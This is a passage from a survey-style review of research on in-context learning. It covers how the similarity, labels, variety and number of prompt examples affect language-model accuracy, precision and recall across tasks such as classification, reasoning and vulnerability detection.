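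*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a test on 1,057 items whose prompts each showed three correctly labelled examples. Giving these examples wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them did, so wrong labels do harm beyond the loss of correct ones. Giving all three the same wrong label lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than giving them different wrong labels. This is what one would expect if each example acts as a vote for its label, because a wrong label with three votes is more likely to beat the correct label than any of three wrong labels with one vote each.

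The effect of deletion was less like a simple vote. Deleting the last remaining correct example lowered performance by 10.1 points more than deleting the one before it, even when the prompt contained no wrong labels. This may be because only that last example showed that the correct label was an option, which would be a form of task recognition.

A correctly labeled example does not always help. Qiu and Peng (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered the inputs of examples but kept each one a correct instance of the task. Accuracy often fell substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

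### Combining the two explanations

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, argue that both explanations are right under different conditions. Their framework is a coordinate system with two axes. The horizontal axis, which they call perception, is whether the prompt contains an example similar to the test input. The vertical axis, cognition, is whether the model recognises the task. This gives four cases:

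| | Similar example in the prompt | No similar example |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recognises the task** | It uses both its training and the similar example's label | It relies on its training, and extra examples add little |
| **Model does not recognise the task** | It copies the similar example's label | It fails, and often gives the first example's label |

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model recognises a task by looking at its internal state at the labels in the prompt. They converted the state at each layer into a ranked list of words and found the rank of a word that describes the task. The score is 1 divided by the best rank that word reached at any layer. In a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, the word "capital" ranked first at layer 17 of Llama 2 7B, for a score of 1. When they replaced the cities with "bar" and "foo", the score fell to 0. The measure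 depends on choosing a suitable word, which is easy for capitals but harder for tasks with no obvious name.

In tests, eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters recognised the tasks of judging film reviews, naming capitals and naming the colours of objects. They did not recognise the tasks of sorting questions by type and labelling emotions in conversations.

As in *Z-ICL*, Zhao and colleagues included the test input among the examples. On tasks the models recognised, a copy with the correct label generally raised accuracy compared with a prompt without similar examples, although two of the chat models did slightly worse. A copy with the wrong label lowered accuracy on these tasks. Smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label, while larger ones more often gave the answer they had learned in training. On tasks the models did not recognise, however, larger models repeated the wrong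 label more often than smaller ones, probably because they were better at detecting the match.

The framework also accounts for the conflicting evidence about whether more examples help. When models recognised the task and the prompt contained no similar examples, one example was much better than none, but adding more made little difference. When they did not recognise the task, accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew from one to 12, since a longer prompt is more likely to include an example similar to the test input.

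How well a model recognises a task can change with the wording of the prompt. Adding an instruction to a prompt for sorting questions raised one Llama 2 model's recognition score from almost zero to 0.083, and a single example worked much better with an instruction than without. Most prompts now include an instruction, and current models are far more capable than Llama 2, so models probably fail to recognise common tasks less often than they did in 2024.

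The two explanations can also be put into one formula. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* predicts answers by adding a similarity-weighted count of the examples' labels to the model's own preference before it sees any examples. In a simplified version, each label's score is

ln(p) + c × v

where p is the probability that the model gives the label without examples, v is the label's share of the weighted vote, and c is how much the model relies on the vote. Suppose that a model without examples gives a review a 20% chance of being positive and an 80% chance of being negative. The closest example is positive, and at t = 0.1 it gives the positive label 99% of the vote. The model then answers "positive" if c is above about 1.4 and "negative" if it is lower. With c at zero, the examples' labels have no effect, as in task recognition. With a very large c, the model simply follows its neighbours.

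Some evidence suggests that separate parts of a network contribute to the two processes. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the small units that carry out attention. They mainly used Llama 3 8B with eight examples per prompt. Some heads pushed the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, which helps the model recognise the task. Others pushed it towards the correct label and away from the rest.

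In the same study, induction heads appeared to contribute more to task recognition than to choosing between labels. These heads find earlier occurrences of the current text and copy what followed, so they seem well suited to copying the label of a similar example. But the strongest 10% of them ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognising the set of labels and only at about the top 50% for picking the correct one.

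The two abilities may also interfere with each other during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning competed during pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Models were worse at using examples when the competition was stronger.

### Agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier

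If language models learn from neighbours, they should often agree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test input the majority label of its most similar examples. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) tested this with three language models on six classification datasets. For each test input, the language models and the classifier used the same examples, selected by Sentence-BERT similarity.

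Narnoli and Surdeanu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For 50 inputs per dataset, a human annotator also judged whether each example was relevant to its test input. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini with 20 examples. The accuracies come from the full test samples, and the other two columns come from the 50 inputs.

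| Dataset | Share of relevant examples | Agreement (kappa) | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | GPT-4o mini accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 88% | 89% |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive prompts) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 79% | 78% |
| News Category (news topics) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 82% | 87% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 73% | 92% |
| AuTexTification (machine-written text) | 0.27 | 0.02 | 58% | 58% |
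| SemEval-2019 (offensive tweets) | 0.15 | 0.34 | 48% | 73% |

Across the six datasets, the correlation between relevance and agreement was 0.56 with one example per prompt, 0.73 with ten, and 0.80 with 20. Based on the squared correlation for 20 examples, relevance accounts for up to 63% of the variation in agreement between datasets.

This supports learning from neighbours, but less firmly than the size of the correlation suggests. There are only six points, one per dataset, and with so few a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and number of labels. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they have not shown that relevance causes agreement, and propose testing this by changing only the quality of the examples while keeping the model and dataset the same.

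Two accurate methods also agree simply because both are usually right. If the four labels in AG News are equally common, two methods with accuracies of 88% and 89% would have a kappa of about 0.72 even if they made their mistakes independently. The actual kappa on the full test sample was higher, at 0.86, but part of the difference could come from articles that are hard for any method to classify. On AuTexTification, by contrast, GPT-4o mini and the classifier were equally accurate, but their answers were almost unrelated.

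When the examples were less relevant, the language model often did much better than the classifier. On SST-2, GPT-4o mini was 19 points more accurate. Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute this to what the model learned in training, and they tested that explanation by comparing the answers it gave when shown poor examples with those it gave when shown none. Task recognition predicts the same result, since judging film reviews is a task that models know well. But prior knowledge isn't always an advantage. On Implicit Prompts, Qwen 7B scored 44% and the classifier 79%, although both had the same 20 examples.

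Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, tested the effect of similarity by changing the examples while keeping the task and the labels in the prompt the same. They found the most similar examples for each input, then replaced them with less similar ones that had the same labels. Accuracy fell on HWU64, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant with 64 categories, but hardly changed on GoEmotions, where the task is to identify the emotion in a comment.

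They also renamed the labels "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Results got worse on both datasets, but the models still did well on HWU64, while their results on GoEmotions dropped sharply. So the models relied more on similar examples for the assistant requests in HWU64, and more on the meanings of the labels for the emotions in GoEmotions. Both explanations can therefore apply to the same model, to degrees that depend on the task.

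### Similar outputs

Learning from neighbours suggests that a useful example should have the right output as well as a similar input. Trained retrievers provide a way to check this. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* analyses a retriever called EPR, whose training works as follows:

1. Take a labelled item from the pool and treat it as a test input.
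2. Draw a number of candidate examples from the pool.
3. Put each candidate in a prompt by itself, and record the probability that the language model gives to the item's correct output.
4. Treat the candidate with the highest probability as a good example and the one with the lowest as a bad example.
5. Adjust the encoder so that the item's embedding moves closer to the good example and further from the bad one.

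Across ten tasks, the good examples had inputs more similar to the item's input than the bad examples did, which supports ordinary similarity selection. Their outputs were also much more similar to the item's correct output. After training, EPR chose examples whose outputs were closer to the correct output than those of examples chosen at random, by BM25 or by an untrained encoder. The difference was clearest in classification. The pattern appeared with three language models, including Llama 3.

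The kind of input similarity that mattered also varied by task. EPR uses BERT, an encoder with 12 layers. The lower layers mostly capture surface features such as wording, the middle layers grammar, and the upper layers meaning. The trained retriever came to resemble the lower layers for some tasks and the higher layers for others. BM25 also did better than an untrained encoder on two tasks where the trained retriever resembled the lower layers: turning English into computer commands and choosing how a passage continues.

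The preference for similar outputs affects how to interpret the gain from a trained retriever. If most of the examples it finds have the correct label, a language model that chose the most common label among them would often be right, and some of its accuracy would come from the retriever. The same can happen with an untrained encoder when similar inputs usually share a label. The mix of labels the encoder retrieves can also shift the balance between precision and recall.

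### Copying an answer or applying a rule

In most tests, a model would give the same answer whether it copied the closest example or worked out a rule from all the examples. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts for which these two strategies give different answers. A prompt might define four endings for made-up words: "or" for big, "il" for small, "um" for one and "nak" for many. It then includes examples of three of the four combinations, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

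Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the answer that followed the rule, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia 12B copied, while the smaller Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B followed the rule. When the researchers stopped the models from using the ending in the closest example, the copying models' answers changed most. The models that followed the rule were affected more when they could not use the word that indicated what was being asked for, here "many".

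How much a model relies on the closest example can change during pretraining. OLMo 2 7B at first depended mostly on that example, but between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the question came to influence it more than the example did. The model began to choose the correct answer from four options more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but could not write the answer without options until about 3.6 trillion. So a similar example may help one model because it contains the answer, and another because it shows part of a rule.

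### How fine-tuning changes the use of examples

Fine-tuning can also make a model more or less dependent on similar examples, as Malu and colleagues showed in translation experiments. They trained some models with only random examples, some with only similar ones, and some with a mixture. In the mixture, some prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. They also put a paraphrase of the input, with its correct output, in some of the prompts.

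In translation, models trained only with similar examples were weakest when the test prompt contained nothing close to the input. When the prompt did contain a close match, models trained only with random examples did worse than models trained with no examples at all. The mixture worked well or competitively at every level of similarity. Removing the paraphrases from training worsened results for inputs with very close matches, and removing the real similar examples worsened them at medium similarity.

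Malu and colleagues used three measures, which they call probes, to follow what the models were learning:

- **Use of weights.** They compared a model's output with random examples in the prompt to its output with no examples. If the two are nearly the same, the model is relying on what it has learned in training.
- **Use of context.** They put a paraphrase of the test input, with the correct output, among random examples. They then measured how much the model's output resembled each example's output, giving more weight to examples with similar inputs, much as in the weighted vote.
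- **Blind copying.** They shuffled the outputs in the same prompt so that none was next to its own input. A model guided by similarity should repeat the output now attached to the paraphrase, even though it is wrong. Resemblance to any of the other outputs counts as blind copying.

Models trained with random examples steadily came to rely more on their weights and less on the context. Models trained with similar examples kept using the context but relied less on their weights and copied blindly more often. Models trained with a mixture of the two kept both abilities without the extra copying. Training with only relevant examples does little to teach a model which examples to ignore.

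The probes don't separate these behaviours completely. In the blind-copying test, the correct output is still in the prompt, next to the wrong input, so a model that translates well without using the examples can appear to be copying. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the models that relied most on their weights had low copying scores. Malu and colleagues describe the shuffled prompts as a stress test, since no real prompt would look like them. They did not test classification tasks, which provide most of the evidence for the copying effect.

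## When does similarity fail to help, or do harm?

Choosing similar examples works when inputs that look alike call for the same answer, or for the same way of reaching it. Bank customers who write "My card still hasn't come" and "When will my new card arrive?" want to know the same thing, so the label of one message is a good guide to the label of the other. But an encoder can place two textbook problems about trains just as close together because they share almost every word, even though one needs a single division and the other a pair of equations.

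### Similar questions that need different methods

Chung and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with prompts of up to 128 examples. One task was BANKING77, in which the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types of request. The other three required reasoning: competition geometry problems, competition number theory problems, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. In these three, each example included a worked solution and the final answer.

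For every test question, they ranked the candidate questions by cosine similarity and built two prompts, one with the most similar examples and one with the least similar. They compared both with the original examples, which were not chosen by similarity. Three of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, answer without a separate reasoning stage. The other two, both from the Qwen 3 family, write out their reasoning before answering.

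On average across the five models, the most similar examples consistently beat the least similar ones on BANKING77, but consistently did worse than the least similar or the original ones on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged the reasoning models and the other models separately. They show these scores only in graphs, so the size of the losses is unclear.

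They also describe a geometry question where a close match was misleading. Triangle XYZ has a right angle at X, with YX = 60 and XZ = 80. A line from X meets the longest side, YZ, at a right angle at W, and the task is to find WZ. By Pythagoras' theorem, YZ is 100. The small triangle XZW has the same shape as the whole triangle, so WZ/80 = 80/100, and WZ is 64.

The similar example also has right-angled triangles, a diagram and an unknown length, but all its triangles have an angle of 60°. In such a triangle, the shortest side is half the longest, so the solution halves 24 to get 12 and then halves 12 to get 6. Halving the 80 in the test question would give 40, which is wrong. When the prompt included this example, the model tended to reuse the example's steps. A less similar example with a structure closer to the test question's led the model to the right method.

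Averaging over five models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it can't show that similar examples hurt every model. If they lowered four models' scores by 3 points each and raised the fifth's by 2, the average would fall by 2 points, and someone using the fifth model might wrongly conclude that similar examples hurt it. Adding models also doesn't make up for a small or unusual set of questions, because every model answers the same ones.

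The cause of the losses is also less certain than their direction. Examples that resemble the same test question tend to resemble each other, so the prompt may have covered too few methods, even if no example was misleading. Order may also have contributed, since the similar examples ran from most to least similar and the dissimilar ones from least to most. On reasoning tasks, Chung and colleagues found that order mattered more as prompts grew. Rearranging the same 64 examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%.

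Chung and colleagues found some direct evidence that models use the methods in the examples. They kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the solution to the first example. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% for the smaller Qwen 3 model and from 73.1% to 70.6% for the larger one. These drops are small for such a drastic change, so much of the benefit of the examples must have come from something other than their methods.

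Solutions in the model's own style helped more than the dataset's solutions. On geometry with 16 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% with the dataset's solutions and 35.6% with solutions it had written itself, even though Chung and colleagues had kept only the self-written solutions that reached a wrong answer. They suggest that a model can follow its own way of reasoning more easily. The benefit was smaller for stronger models.

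### Matching solution steps

If the trouble is that similar questions can need different methods, one remedy is to compare the methods. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, did this as follows:

1. A language model reads the training questions and lists the operations they require. It starts from 13 general operations, such as selecting an item or doing arithmetic, and adds others where the task needs them.
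2. A language model rewrites each question as a sequence of these operations.
3. An encoder turns the description of each operation into an embedding.
4. An algorithm called dynamic time warping lines up the sequences for the test question and a candidate. It allows one step to match several, and finds the average distance between matched steps.
5. The candidates with the smallest average distance become the in-context examples.

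In one case, the test question was about a remainder. When the list of operations included "modulo", the question became seven steps, and the method matched it with another remainder problem. Without "modulo", the question became nine steps of division, multiplication and subtraction, and the method chose a problem about proportions.

The table shows average accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of questions that require general knowledge and reasoning.

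| Selection method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.4 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 79.5 | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| Embeddings (BERT) | 80.3 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| Embeddings with added diversity | 79.4 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Solution steps | 82.8 | 85.2 | 91.4 |

Choosing examples with matching solution steps did best with all three models, beating plain embeddings by 1.6 to 2.5 points. It also takes more work, because a language model must first decide which steps the test question needs, which is already part of solving it.

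These results also count against the idea that ordinary similarity generally harms reasoning. Examples chosen with embeddings did about as well as random ones with Llama and better with the other two models. The effect varied between models even on the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, embeddings scored 2.0 points below random selection with Qwen and 2.4 points above it with DeepSeek, so averaging the two models would have hidden both effects.

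### Finding the right task but not the useful example

Similarity can fail to pick out the best examples even when every example in the pool shows the right method. Li and colleagues found this in 2026 when they tested an existing vision-language-action model, which controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. The results therefore apply to text models only by analogy.

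The robot worked in a simulator on tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Each task had 20 recordings, and at each moment the model retrieved the four recorded frames closest to its current view. Li and colleagues kept this step and changed only which five recordings the model could draw on. To measure how useful each recording was, they drew 60 random sets of five per task, as in their test of similarity, and had the robot attempt the task with each set from the same ten starting positions. They fitted a regression that predicts a set's success rate from the recordings it contains, and used it to score and rank the recordings.

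In simplified form, the regression is

success rate of a set ≈ average success rate + sum of the scores of its five recordings

The scores for a task add up to zero, so a positive score means a recording tends to be better than the ones it replaces. Because each recording appears in many sets, the regression can estimate its contribution without testing it alone. A penalty on large scores limits how much a few lucky attempts can raise a recording's rank.

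They then tested the five highest-scoring recordings on 40 new starting positions per task, for a total of 760 attempts across 19 tasks. The table compares their success rates with those of other sets of five.

| Recordings available | First 7 tasks | 12 further tasks | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful | 77.5% | 60.0% | 66.4% |
| Most similar | 65.7% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Random | 67.5% | 48.5% | 55.5% |
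| Least useful | 54.6% | 37.5% | 43.8% |

Useful recordings outperformed similar ones by 10.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 16.2 when each task counts as one observation. Similar recordings did no better than random ones, but the interval for that difference runs from −4.2 to 4.5 points, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

Similarity did distinguish between tasks that looked different. Li and colleagues mixed the 20 recordings of one task with 20 from another. When the tasks took place in different scenes, the five most similar recordings always belonged to the right task. When the tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal, about half of the five came from the wrong task, as expected by chance.

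The model's performance depends heavily on seeing recordings of the right task. On eight tasks it had not seen in training, replacing all the recordings with those of another task lowered its success rate from 26.2% to 0.6%. But in the main experiment all 20 recordings already showed the right task, so choosing them by similarity could not help further. The same may be true of text. Similarity can help find examples with the right label in a pool with many labels, but it helps less when every candidate already has that label.

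Limiting the choice to the most similar recordings may even have done harm. On the first seven tasks, the robot succeeded in 72.5% of attempts when all 20 recordings were available and 65.7% when only the five most similar were, though chance could explain the gap. The benefit of choosing useful recordings over similar ones was 12.9 points in sets of three, but only 0.7 in sets of ten. Two random sets of ten from the same 20 recordings share five members on average, which leaves less room for a difference.

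Measuring usefulness takes 600 attempts per task, about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. A faster method is to try ten random sets ten times each and keep the best one. This reached 73.8% on the first seven tasks, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the scores for similar recordings and the most useful ones. A language-model user with labelled data could likewise test several sets of examples and keep the one that scores best.

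### Earlier contrary results

Some evidence from before 2026 suggested that selecting examples by similarity could hurt performance. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of prompt engineering for knowledge graph question answering* (2025), Kosten, Nooralahzadeh and Stockinger had GPT-3.5 translate questions into SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. The test had 1,034 questions, and the examples came from a pool of 8,659.

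| Examples in the prompt | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 39% |
| 3 | 49% | 42% |
| 5 | 51% | 46% |

Kosten and colleagues describe similarity selection as 4% worse than random selection, but the gaps in their scores are 7, 7 and 5 points. The random results are averages over ten runs that varied by only about a point, so a lucky draw doesn't explain the difference. Similar and random examples both helped greatly, since GPT-3.5 scored only 8% without any examples.

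Kosten and colleagues suggest that random examples expose the model to a wider range of queries. Another possible reason is that they measured similarity using only the questions, while the correct query also depends on how the graph is built. In a graph about concerts, a link may run from each concert to its stadium but not back, and a query that follows the link the wrong way returns nothing. A similarly worded question about another graph could require a link in the opposite direction. Kosten and colleagues did not test either explanation.

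Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?* that similarity can improve performance on one kind of question and harm it on another. They gave GPT-4 two sets of multiple-choice questions, one covering ten varied tasks and the other covering kidney medicine. The more similar the example was to the question, the more it improved the score. They also wrote open questions in physics and computer science, and six people graded the answers for completeness, logic and truthfulness. On these questions, the most relevant background text led to the worst answers on average, and adding no text led to the best.

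Li and colleagues suggest that relevant text can limit the model to one approach to an open question. But the multiple-choice and open-question tests also differed in the kind of text added, which was a solved example for multiple choice and usually a passage of information for the open questions. For one open question about the speed of an electron with a given wavelength, the relevant text supplied the formula and the electron's mass, which GPT-4 probably knew already.

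The multiple-choice result also has a simpler explanation. Some of the examples came from a different task or subject, and these were probably the least similar. The trend may therefore show mainly that examples of the right task are better than examples of the wrong one. Some groups in the comparison were also tiny, with one or seven questions.

### The number of examples

When examples are chosen by similarity, those added later to a prompt match the test input less closely than the first ones. If performance falls as the prompt grows, the cause could be either the extra length or the weaker matches.

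In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on classifying software requirements, with up to 160 examples in the prompt. In the larger of their two datasets, the models had to separate functional requirements, which describe what the software should do, from non-functional ones, such as speed or security. The researchers drew examples from each class in turn, using TF-IDF to choose those closest to the test input.

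Four of the models, including GPT-4o, did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start. Weaker matches can't be the whole explanation for the declines, because Mistral improved with the same examples. Tang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well each model handles long prompts. On the smaller dataset, Llama 3.2 3B gave almost random answers, or the same answer every time, once the prompt had more than 20 examples.

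Adding examples does not always lower scores, especially in newer models. On the geometry problems that Chung and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% with 16 examples and 75.8% with 128. The larger Qwen 3 model improved from 66.2% to 73.1%, but the whole gain came between 64 and 128 examples, so a test that stopped at 64 would have shown no benefit.

The advantage of similar examples over random ones usually shrinks as prompts include more examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* tested two Gemini models with up to 200 examples. On TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types, similarity selection hardly improved beyond 50 examples, while random selection kept improving. On sentence pairs, arithmetic problems and a test of choosing software tools, random selection came close to similarity selection within 200 examples. The closest matches provide most of the benefit,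 and examples further down the ranking add little more than random ones would.

For this reason, the study used mixed prompts, which combined 20 similar examples with a fixed block of 30 to 180 others. The block was either random or chosen to represent the main groups among the test inputs. Both versions matched similarity selection where it had been the best method, and beat it on the sentence pairs and the tool test. On the tool test, similar examples alone did no better than a prompt with no examples, while random ones helped and the mixture helped most.

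The mixture also takes much less computation. A language model compares each part of a prompt with the other parts, so the computation needed to process a new prompt grows roughly with the square of its length. Processing 200 new examples of equal length takes about 200² = 40,000 units of computation. If the model has already processed 180 of them, the other 20 take about 20 × 180 + 20² = 4,000 units, or a tenth as much.

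### Similar or varied examples

The case for variety is that the examples closest to a test input are often nearly identical to each other, so some of them add little. Selection methods can allow for this by rewarding differences between the examples. One such method, a determinantal point process, scores a pair of examples as

r₁² × r₂² × (1 − c²)

where r₁ and r₂ measure how relevant each example is to the test input, and c is the similarity between the two examples. If both have a relevance of 0.9 and their similarity to each other is 0.95, the score is about 0.06. Replacing one with an example whose relevance is only 0.6, but whose similarity to the other is 0.2, raises the score to 0.28. The method would choose the second pair.

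In tests by Ji and colleagues, adding this kind of variety to selection by embeddings lowered the average score by 0.6 to 1.0 points with all three models. Their four datasets involve reasoning, where the case for variety should be strong.

The results for images are more mixed. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, trained a program to choose examples by rewarding it when a vision-language model's estimates became more accurate. The program learned to pick images that were relevant to the test image but different from each other. The table shows the average error of Google's Gemma 3 4B when given eight examples.

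| Estimate | No examples | Random | Most similar | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a person, in years | 6.10 | 14.86 | 7.61 | 7.05 |
| Quality of ordinary photos | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Quality of artificially distorted images | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Beauty of a photo | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Attractiveness of a face | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that variety helps with objective estimates and similarity with subjective ones. The distinction is less clear than that, because the quality scores for ordinary photos also came from people's ratings. It may matter more whether the encoder captures the feature that determines the score. The distorted images all came from 81 originals, and in one case the most similar examples were all other versions of the test picture, which shared its content but not necessarily its quality.

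The trained program's advantage can't be attributed to variety alone, because when the task was estimating ages, it also chose people whose ages were closer to the right answer than those in the most similar examples. On the first two tasks in the table, Gemma did best with no examples, so it is worth checking that examples help before choosing between similar and varied ones.

Varied examples do clear harm when there are many labels and the label depends mostly on the topic, because they can miss the right label, as random examples can. If the 77 labels in BANKING77 are equally common, 20 random examples have only a 23% chance of including the right one. On TREC, which is much the same kind of task, random selection still trailed similarity selection at 200 examples. A fixed block of 50 varied examples also did worse. Replacing 20 of them with examples similar to the test input raised accuracy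 by more than 11 points with Gemini Flash and more than 6 with Gemini Pro, matching a prompt made up entirely of similar examples in both cases.

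## Do similar examples raise precision or recall?

Similar examples raise precision on some tasks and recall on others, and sometimes they lower both. A search found no study that correlates the similarity of examples to the test input with precision and recall separately. The evidence comes from comparisons of selection methods, in which researchers run the same test with similar examples and with random ones, and report precision and recall for both. These comparisons are uncommon because most papers report only accuracy or F1. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* lists 12 earlier studies of language models as text classifiers, and only two of them report precision and recall.

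### Why the effect can go either way

Suppose 20 of 100 restaurant reviews report food poisoning, and a health inspector wants to find them. A model reads each review and answers "yes" or "no". The table shows invented results for three kinds of prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | True positives | False positives | Missed reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15/30 = 0.50 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.60 |
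| Near-miss negatives | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mostly positive neighbours | 18 | 22 | 2 | 18/40 = 0.45 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0.60 |

A near-miss negative is an item that looks like a positive but isn't one, such as the review "I felt sick when I saw the bill". If the prompt includes this review with the label "no", the model has evidence that the word "sick" is not enough for a "yes". In the invented test, it then raises nine fewer false alarms but misses one more real report, so precision rises a lot and recall falls a little.

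When most of the neighbours are real reports, the prompt for a test review that mentions feeling sick includes several similar reviews labelled "yes", and the copying effect makes the model more likely to answer "yes" too. The model finds three more real reports than with random examples, but it also wrongly flags seven more reviews.

The encoder ignores the labels, so similarity selection could produce either prompt, depending on the candidate pool. If the pool consists of saved food-poisoning reports and some ordinary reviews, it contains few near misses, and the neighbours of a suspicious review will mostly be positive. A pool made by labelling every review with a word like "sick" or "ill" in it contains many near misses. If real reports are very rare in the pool, even a real report may have only negative neighbours, and the model may then miss it.

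Switching from random examples to mostly positive neighbours leaves F1 at 0.60. The model misses two reports instead of five, but an inspector who follows up every "yes" would have to read 40 reviews instead of 30.

### Similar and random examples compared

In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each prompt had 20 labelled programs, either chosen at random or the nearest to the test program by cosine similarity.

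Each cell in the table gives the percentage with random examples, then with similar ones. Figures for Gemma and Qwen are averages over five runs, and those for GPT-5 mini come from a single run. A dash means no precision figure is available.

| Test set (items) | Gemma 3 4B, precision | Gemma 3 4B, recall | GPT-5 mini, precision | GPT-5 mini, recall | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, precision | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, recall |
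|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul (300) | 57.1 → 51.1 | 46.7 → 53.7 | 59.8 → 62.4 | 36.7 → 45.3 | 74.1 → 63.2 | 30.3 → 75.9 |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript (189) | 72.6 → 75.9 | 91.4 → 97.5 | 84.5 → 84.9 | 87.6 → 86.1 | – → 76.8 | 75.0 → 86.6 |
| PrimeVul (200) | 55.3 → 52.0 | 37.3 → 64.8 | 55.6 → 54.9 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 52.8 → 39.0 | 23.2 → 6.0 |
| SVEN, C and C++ (90) | 50.3 → 42.8 | 77.8 → 18.7 | 57.9 → 55.4 | 73.3 → 68.9 | – → 56.7 | 42.2 → 4.0 |
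| SVEN, Python (76) | 56.1 → 64.1 | 63.2 → 61.1 | 80.6 → 94.1 | 76.3 → 84.2 | 70.7 → 84.5 | 43.2 → 71.6 |

In the 13 comparisons with figures for both precision and recall, both rose in four and both fell in three. Recall rose while precision fell in four, and precision rose while recall fell in two. Recall also changed much more, from a loss of 59 points to a gain of 46, while precision never changed by more than 14 points.

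The clearest improvement was on the Python programs, where precision rose with all three models. With random examples, GPT-5 mini found 29 of the 38 vulnerable programs and raised 7 false alarms. With similar examples, it found 32 and raised 2 false alarms. On the C and C++ programs from the same collection, recall fell with all three models. Hannan and colleagues conclude that choosing examples carefully can help for Python and JavaScript but has little effect for C and C++.

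They don't establish why. Some of their datasets pair vulnerable code with a non-vulnerable version. If the two versions differ by only a line or so, a test program's neighbours are weak evidence of its label. But SVEN's Python programs come from paired data too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Similar examples did worse than random ones in a test reported in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), in which models separated subjective English sentences from objective ones. On the subjective sentences, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.60 with random examples, and 0.52 and 0.62 with similar ones. For every 100 subjective sentences, it found 60 and mislabeled about 27 objective sentences as subjective with random examples, compared with 62 and about 57 with similar ones. With examples chosen to be unlike the test sentence, its recall was 0.73. For every model tested,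 random examples gave a higher F1, averaged over the two classes, than similar ones.

GPT-4o mini may have flagged more sentences because most of the neighbours were subjective. It may also have become worse at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. A single pair of precision and recall figures isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### A shifted threshold or better discrimination

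A model that answers "yes" or "no" gives each answer a probability, and it normally answers "yes" when "yes" is more likely than "no". Examples can raise or lower the probability of "yes" for all test inputs together, so that some inputs cross this cut-off but their order from most to least likely stays the same. This shifted threshold usually trades precision for recall or the reverse, and a user could get the same result by moving the cut-off instead of changing the examples.

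Examples can also improve discrimination by making the model rank actual positives above negatives more often, which allows precision and recall to improve together.

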